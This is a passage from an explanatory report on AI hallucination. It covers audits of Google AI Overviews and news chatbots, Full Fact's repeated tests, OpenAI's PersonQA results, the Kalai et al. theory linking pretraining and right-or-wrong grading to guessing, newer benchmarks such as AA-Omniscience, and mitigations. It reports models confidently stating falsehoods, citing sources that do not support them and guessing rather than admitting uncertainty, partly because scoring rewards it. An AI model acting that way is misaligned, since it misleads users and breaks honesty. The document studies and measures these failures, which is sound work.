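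Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains the method. A program ran each search in a browser, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the answer with the known one, and Oumi's own model checked every claim against the cited passages. Oumi could assess 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews in this way:

| Result | Share of overviews |
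|---|---|
| Correct, and the cited passages supported every claim | 39% |
| Correct, but with at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| Incorrect | 9% |

An unsupported claim may still be true. The model may have drawn on a part of the page that the link did not point to, or on a page that Google did not show. Still, a user who tried to check a correct answer in full would have failed more than half the time.

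The answers also seemed to become less well supported as accuracy improved. Between the two rounds, the share of overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The *Times* presented these figures as shares of the correct answers, but Webb gives them as shares of all answers. They are based on only 158 queries that Oumi could compare in both rounds, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

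Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied convincingly to the first point that Google has its own corrected version of the test, and that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. The second objection is stronger, because OpenAI deliberately wrote hard questions for the test, and most searches are easier. This undermines the enormous totals that newspapers derived from the study. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gets 225 billion false summaries a year by applying the 9% error rate to half of Google's five trillion annual searches, but nobody has shown that the rate holds for simple searches, such as those for opening hours.

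In Google's own test, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time. Compared with Oumi's 9%, this suggests that retrieval removes roughly two-thirds of the errors on such questions. The comparison is loose. The Decoder notes that Google's search was using a less capable version of the model when Oumi tested it, which would make the benefit of retrieval larger, but Oumi also left out overviews whose citations it could not trace.

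News questions are harder for AI assistants. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked a shared set of 30 questions in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025, and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing faults were the most common, at 31%, and included missing links and links that did not support the claim. Inaccuracy followed at 20% and missing context at 14%.

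The 20% figure for accuracy is therefore closer to a hallucination rate than the headline 45%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact, much as AI Overviews had done with the glue joke a year earlier. It also linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information.

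The assistants did worst on fast-moving or complicated stories. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, they gave answers with significant problems other than sourcing 47% of the time, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Access to a search engine seems to make assistants very unlikely to decline, even when the search finds little.

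The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, because they were judging how AI companies treat broadcasters' work and they want more control over its use. They also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few users do this, and it may have caused some of the bad citations. These objections apply less to the trend. In the BBC's ratings alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one.

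A chatbot that searches the web can also fail to correct a false premise in the question. The British consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT answered confidently without correcting the allowance to £20,000. Copilot made the same mistake, according to TechRound. A search for ways to invest the money may not bring up the page that states the limit.

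Results from 2026 are mixed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported better results. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they did better than both ordinary search engines and the AI summaries above search results.

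### Full Fact's repeated questions

Most audits run each query once or twice, which is a weakness because the same query can produce a correct overview and an incorrect one seconds apart. The search results also change over time, and the developer may replace the model without telling anyone.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, based on repeated answers to 22 questions that Full Fact staff marked by hand. They assessed accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes gave an old policy or figure as current, and several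 described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Because the benchmark has only 22 questions, it is better for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are.

A separate trial shows more directly how answers change when new pages appear. From February 2026, Full Fact asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about circulating claims just before publishing its own articles on them, then asked again after publication. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not give the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated. Several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, but all of them corrected their answers after the fact check appeared.

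Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as genuine. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Both companies that replied objected to the method. Full Fact had used the programming interface for developers, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also said that sending links to social media posts, instead of the pictures themselves, affected the results. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, which was true of two of the three. It had also retested the claims on the Gemini website, where the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the chatbot could already find the fact checks online. The original trial was harder because nobody had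 yet published the answers.

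## OpenAI's explanation of why models guess

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI promoted them for hard problems in mathematics, coding and science. But on PersonQA, an internal test of publicly available facts about people, both made far more false claims than the older o1. OpenAI (2025) published the results in the models' system card:

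| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the two published figures from 100%, and should consist mostly of abstentions. This assumes that both figures are shares of all questions. OpenAI did not state this, but if they were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100% and leave no remainder.

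OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world. It said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones, but that finding the cause would take more research. The figures fit this description. By the same subtraction, o3 answered about 92% of the questions and o1 63%. Of the 29 extra percentage points, 12 were correct answers and 17 were false ones. When o1 failed to give the right answer, it gave a false one about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for o3.

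The difference was much smaller on SimpleQA, where the rate of false answers rose only from 44% to 51%. Willison (2025) also noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but it is still odd that a more capable model guesses so much more readily.

Five months later, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, published a general theory of hallucination that does not analyse o3 specifically. They argue that pretraining produces errors even when the training text is error-free, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

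### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese developer, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Some models never make a false statement, so it is not obvious that pretraining has to lead to them. For example, a program could always reply "I don't know" or recite random documents from an accurate training set. But pretraining is meant to match the probabilities of the language in general, including text the model has not seen, and neither program does that. A model that matched them perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

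To show what happens between these extremes, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging whether one is valid. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and erroneous ones, E, and assume that the training text contains only statements from V. Half the items in their test come from the training distribution, and half are drawn at random from E, with every error equally likely.

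The model itself can serve as the judge in this test. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements, and otherwise rejects it. The main theorem, in its simplest form, is:

e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here e is the generative error rate, the probability that the model writes an erroneous statement, and m is the misclassification rate, the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

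The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting an erroneous statement. Erroneous statements share half of the test equally, so each one the judge accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to its error rate. The judge accepts a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and any such probability is more than twice 1/(2|E|). Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

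Now suppose the judge rejects a valid statement. Valid statements appear in the test at half their training probability, so doubling the probability of these mistakes gives the total probability of the rejected statements in the training distribution. The model gives the rejected statements the same total probability, to within δ. Very little of it, at most |V|/|E|, can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

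The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix in the test, and the proof does not depend on how the model produces its text. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing instead attributes the factor to mistakes that accumulate as a model predicts one word after another.

Birthdays illustrate the theorem. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no judge can do better on average than a coin toss, so m is one half. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If δ is zero and every answer to such questions in the training text is a date, the model must be wrong at least 99% of the time. Blind guessing would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is close to this bound.

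The theorem says little unless δ is small. It is a measure of calibration, though a weak one, since it checks only a single threshold. (A model that gave every statement the same probability would know nothing and still have a δ of zero.) Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, show why pretraining tends to make it small. Multiply the probability of every accepted statement by 1 + α, where α is a small number, and rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to one. The loss, which is the quantity that pretraining reduces, then changes by

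ln(1 + αq) − P ln(1 + α)

where q is the model's total probability for the accepted statements and P is the training distribution's. For very small α this is about α(q − P). Unless q equals P, a slight adjustment up or down would lower the loss, so a model that training has optimised well should have a δ near zero.

The notes also apply the theorem to models that never err. A program that always replies "I don't know" gives all its probability to that one statement. When used to judge whether statements are valid, it therefore wrongly rejects nearly every other valid one, and 2m is close to 1. But δ is also close to 1, so the two terms cancel in the bound. A badly calibrated model can thus avoid the errors the bound would otherwise require, but pretraining pushes models towards good calibration.

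Some errors come from poor reasoning rather than missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better procedure can fix this kind of error, but more reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the model's training data. This may partly explain why o3 still hallucinated on PersonQA despite thinking for longer.

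### Facts that appear only once

The theory's best-known result is about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024 that did not include questions or the option of declining to answer.

The model may remember the facts it has seen only once, but their share gives an estimate of how many facts it has missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of species new to the list. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it. A calibrated model still gives dates for the people whose birthdays are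 missing about as often as the training source would, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

In full, for N training examples, the error rate satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

e ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and w is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays). The square-root term can be large. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples, but 18% with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above s, so nobody can raise this bound by much.

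The result depends on simplifying assumptions: each answer is random and unrelated to the others, there is only one way to write it, and questions come up as often as they do in the training text. People who mostly ask about Einstein will see fewer errors than the bound suggests, and people who ask about their neighbours will see more. The exact wording of a dissertation title is nearly random, although a good guesser could get the subject right.

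In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. They then gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. These results match the theory's predictions, though a simulation with a few thousand examples differs greatly from a commercial model.

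Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. Using the 2024 framework, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that the important quantity is the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more training data alone does not prevent it.

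The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned long multiplication can correctly multiply two numbers it has never seen together. In ordinary use, a chatbot constantly has to say new things, many of which follow from rules it has learned.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

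Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct, its expected score is 0.6 points for answering and 0 for abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

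If each error instead loses three points, the same model's expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

More generally, if p is the chance that the answer is right and k is the penalty for an error, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Someone who wants the model to answer only when it is more than t confident should therefore set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives a penalty of t/(1 − t).

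| Confidence threshold t | Points lost per error | Expected score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

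OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own small models on SimpleQA:

| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. A model that never answered would score zero, so even GPT-5-thinking-mini guessed too much for that rule. However, nobody had told either model about a penalty. The models also differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates, but not that grading caused the difference.

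The same calculation reverses the order of o1 and o3 on PersonQA. o3 leads by 59 to 47 on accuracy alone, but o1 leads by 31 to 26 when each error loses a point. Training that rewarded correct answers without penalising false ones would have favoured a model like o3, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm that it trained its models this way.

### Telling the model the rules

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI researchers use them. The first is to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for errors in the question itself, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. If the rule is hidden, a higher penalty favors models that guess less, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. If the rule is stated,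 one model can do best under every penalty by adjusting when it answers. Testers can then check whether it becomes more careful as the threshold rises.

The second change is to put these rules into the main benchmarks. A separate hallucination test has little influence if improving on it can lower a developer's scores on hundreds of other tests.

Horokh and Rizzo describe an experiment that supports the first proposal. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each SimpleQA question twice. The system returned the first answer if the two answers matched and abstained otherwise. This check reduced hallucination but also accuracy, since some of the discarded answers were right. When the prompt did not state the scoring rule, the check lowered the models' net score. When the prompt stated the rule and offered partial credit for abstaining, all four models abstained more often,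 and the check raised their score.

Researchers have since used penalties in several ways. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a four-point penalty, equivalent to an 80% threshold, to products that use retrieval, without disclosing it, to measure how they behave as sold. *I-CALM* (2026) states the payoffs in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) covers training models to follow whatever threshold the user sets.

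No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Under the simplest rule, which deducts one point per error, a model should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be fine for a quiz, but it is too low for a question about a lift's maximum load. The same kind of fact can also vary in importance. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but it could matter a great deal if a hospital uses it to identify a patient.

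### Objections

The theorems about pretraining apply to base models, so the singleton bound does not set a minimum error rate for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which go through post-training. Post-training can change how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

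Kalai and colleagues explicitly deny that hallucinations are inevitable for anything other than base models, although Xing takes their paper to have proved them "mathematically inevitable". They note that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Such a program would be a poor chatbot, and the theory does not establish how useful a model can be while rarely making things up.

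The argument about grading is less well supported than the theorems. The arithmetic correctly shows what a test rewards, but developers choose their own reward signals for training. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Any effect would be indirect, through developers who train their models to score well. That is plausible, but testing it would mean training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

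GPT-5-thinking-mini also weakens the strongest version of the argument, because OpenAI released it even though it abstained on half of a well-known test and most leaderboards still counted only correct answers. Benchmarks are one incentive among several, and user ratings may be just as important, since users may prefer a specific falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess either, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful. That incentive could help explain why the assistants in the European broadcasters' study almost never declined to answer, although nobody has traced that behaviour to how their developers graded them.

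Xing's main objection is commercial. In the Live Science article, Xing predicts that if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users would probably leave for a chatbot that answered. Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper, but the paper contains no estimate of how often a chatbot would abstain in ordinary use. GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate on SimpleQA can't serve as one, because SimpleQA consists of hard questions. The evidence about users is also thin. Xing mentions an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people paid less attention to displays that flagged uncertain measurements than to confident ones, even when the confident readings turned out to be wrong. The worry is still reasonable, because a company that makes its chatbot more cautious risks losing users immediately, while users may never notice the errors it avoided.

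Xing also argues that estimating confidence takes extra computing, because the system has to generate and compare several answers. This would be expensive for a free chatbot, though worthwhile in finance or medicine, where errors do more damage. OpenAI's summary, published before Xing's article, partly addresses this point by noting that recognising one's limits can be easier than finding the right answer. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline to answer a question in it, whereas one with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Even so, caution can take more computing. The experiment that asked every question twice roughly doubled the computing for each answer.

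A chatbot can also leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user needs or give a less precise answer, instead of answering confidently or refusing. For Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" would have been true and somewhat useful. The proposed scoring has no category for such a reply unless the grader counts it as correct, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") are incomplete. The scheme also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout.

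## How often current models guess, and how the rate is lowered

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that puts much of Kalai and colleagues' proposal into practice. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. It does not state a confidence threshold, so each model has to judge how confident it needs to be.

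### How AA-Omniscience works

An automated system writes the questions, taking facts from authoritative publications in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. It rewrites or discards questions that are ambiguous or that depend on the wording of one source. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system also tests the questions on models from several developers to make sure the final set is hard. The original version had 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped those that had become too easy, leaving 3,000 in the current version.

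Models get no web access or documents, so the test measures what they can recall. Another language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, and 28.0 counts as incorrect. If the model says it is not certain, the question counts as not attempted.

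If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that a model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to get right. Those wrong answers may be a small share of all the questions.

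Scores were very low when the test came out in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. GPT-5 at high effort shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. (Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.)

There is little sign that developers have distorted the results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) by training on the 600 questions it made public. Across 86 models, net scores in v1.1 averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. A bigger limitation is that the test instructs models to abstain when unsure. Ordinary users seldom give that instruction, so the same models may guess more often in everyday use.

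### Why the three measures disagree

The table shows results on v1.1 from October and November 2026, per 100 questions. The accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the benchmark's page, and the figures for the other models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The wrong answers, the "neither" column, Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy were calculated from the published numbers, with some rounding.

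| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 4% |

Fable has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must have answered 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Fable has the highest accuracy, the highest net score and the worst hallucination rate in the table. Opus has a better hallucination rate, but it gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so there is no reason to prefer it for this kind of question.

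OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at max effort, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked its accuracy second, behind Fable's. Its accuracy was therefore between 65% and 79%, so it answered about 12% to 20% of all questions wrongly.

Unlike the net score, the hallucination rate can get worse when a model improves. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable correctly answered one that it had previously skipped. It would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12 in 21 (57%) to 12 in 20 (60%). This also affects the company's overall ranking. According to its methodology page, accuracy counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Fable's combined points from these two measures would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00.

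Comparing rates between models is also awkward because the models miss different questions. The 21 that Fable misses are probably harder, on average, than the 42 that Carbon misses.

The best model for a given use depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. With a penalty of one point per error, Fable scores highest by a wide margin. Carbon overtakes it at a penalty of roughly three points, which corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold, and Argon overtakes Carbon at roughly four. Fable would suit a lawyer who wants leads and will look up every case. Argon would suit a program that fills in a drug database when nobody checks the entries, provided someone can deal with the many blanks.

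An abstaining model is also useful when search is available, because its abstentions show when a search is needed. Suppose a program searches the web only when the model abstains, and the search gives the right answer nine times out of ten. If everything in the "neither" column counts as an abstention, Argon would end up with about 93 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, and Fable with about 87 and 13. Searching for every question would avoid relying on the model's judgement, but it costs more.

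### Longer conversations

Much of what people ask chatbots is not a short question with one right answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model, acting as the user, generated two follow-up questions, and the tested model had to cite its sources.

For law, research and medicine, a checking program picked out individual claims and looked up their cited sources, reading the full text where necessary. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support the claim, so a true statement with a bad citation also counted. For programming, it counted a whole reply as a hallucination if the code used a nonexistent package or function. These percentages therefore can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience.

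| Share hallucinated | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |

Search helped greatly in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law, and Opus did slightly worse with it in programming. These models date from late 2025, and later ones may well do better.

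Search mainly reduced invented references. On the research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7%, but the share of claims that the cited source did not support fell only to 30%. For GPT-5.2, that second share was still 52%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that has seen only a paper's title and summary can cite the paper correctly and still invent its contents.

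In the fields that required citations, hallucination increased over the three turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later, which supports the idea that a model builds on its own mistakes once they are part of its input. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. For example, a user might first ask for a whole program and then ask why one function is slow, which gives the model less opportunity to invent things. The trend may not continue at the same pace in conversations much longer than three turns.

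### Getting easy questions right every time

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for a different weakness, occasional failure on easy questions. It has 544 prompts in families of four closely related questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The main score is the share of families that a model gets right consistently, across all the variants and repeated attempts.

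The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their consistency scores were lower, from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small error rates add up quickly. If its failures are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The weakest model that Kelly and colleagues chart scored 18.6%.

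The exam tells us less about hallucinated facts than its name might suggest, since 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. It also exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because every original question had to be one that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. It is a useful warning for anyone who plans to run the same simple task thousands of times without supervision.

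### Training a model to abstain

The most direct way to reduce guessing is to train the model to abstain. In one common method, the developer asks the model each training question several times and checks how often it is right. If it usually fails, the developer makes "I don't know" the target answer; otherwise the target is the correct answer. Another method is reinforcement learning with a reward that scores a wrong answer below an abstention.

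Training a model to decline questions when it is unsure also removes some correct answers, because an unsure model is still right some of the time. If it drops ten answers that each had a 30% chance of being correct, it avoids about seven errors and loses about three correct answers. It loses more if the training also makes it decline questions it could have answered confidently.

Models can abstain more often with little loss of accuracy. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini was almost as accurate as o4-mini despite abstaining far more often. OpenAI's larger models also improved, with no loss of accuracy. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at max effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since these are different models, better training in abstention may have reduced the number of correct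 answers while greater knowledge made up the difference.

This kind of progress is easy to lose. The rate on v1.1 rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though greater knowledge could account for some of that increase because of how the rate is calculated. More generally, reinforcement learning itself can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions, according to research that Fan and colleagues cite.

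### Comparing several answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have the system abstain when repeated answers disagree, as in the experiment that asked every SimpleQA question twice. Disagreement can be difficult to detect because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's the capital of France, Paris".

Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which *Nature* published in 2024. Their method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

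H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If a chatbot gives ten different dates for Kalai's birthday, H is ln 10, or about 2.3. If nine of the ten answers agree, H is about 0.33, and if all ten agree, H is zero. The system abstains when H is above a chosen limit.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. If the entropies of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an entropy limit that caught half of the wrong answers would also discard about 13% of the right ones, and one that caught 80% would discard about 38%. Real entropies do not follow bell curves exactly, but the losses clearly rise steeply as the limit gets stricter.

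However, the answers can agree and still be wrong, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it all ten times. The method will not detect such errors. Generating the extra answers also typically multiplies the computing by five to ten.

For the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, a system could give the model's most common answer across repeated attempts instead of abstaining. This would correct many occasional errors while still answering questions the model usually gets right, but it would not help with a picture that the model misreads every time.

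### Signs inside the model

A model's internal activity may indicate whether it has learned a fact, and a developer could read this from a single answer. In March 2025, Anthropic described such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One pattern of activity, on by default, leads the model to say it can't answer. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a second pattern switches off the first and the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated the second pattern for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model stated that he played chess.

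This mechanism could go wrong without any interference if a name is slightly familiar. The model would recognise the name, stop declining and then have no fact to offer. An experiment in *HalluHard* fits this well. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate on the obscure ones. The paper attributes this to the incentive to guess, because a model that has seen traces of a paper has some chance of being right. Both explanations may be true, since training that rewards guessing could be what leads a model to answer when a name is only slightly familiar.

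Researchers train probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is reliable. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from one answer, which removes nearly all of the extra computing needed to sample several. The probes were somewhat less accurate than sampling, so a system that relies on them would have to discard more correct answers to catch the same number of errors. Only the developer can use probes on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because outsiders can't see its internal activity.

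### Reasoning for longer

Reasoning before answering can reduce hallucination, but more reasoning does not always help. In the legal part of *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46% of its claims with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus 4.5's rate hardly changed, from 46% at low effort to 45% at high. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one.

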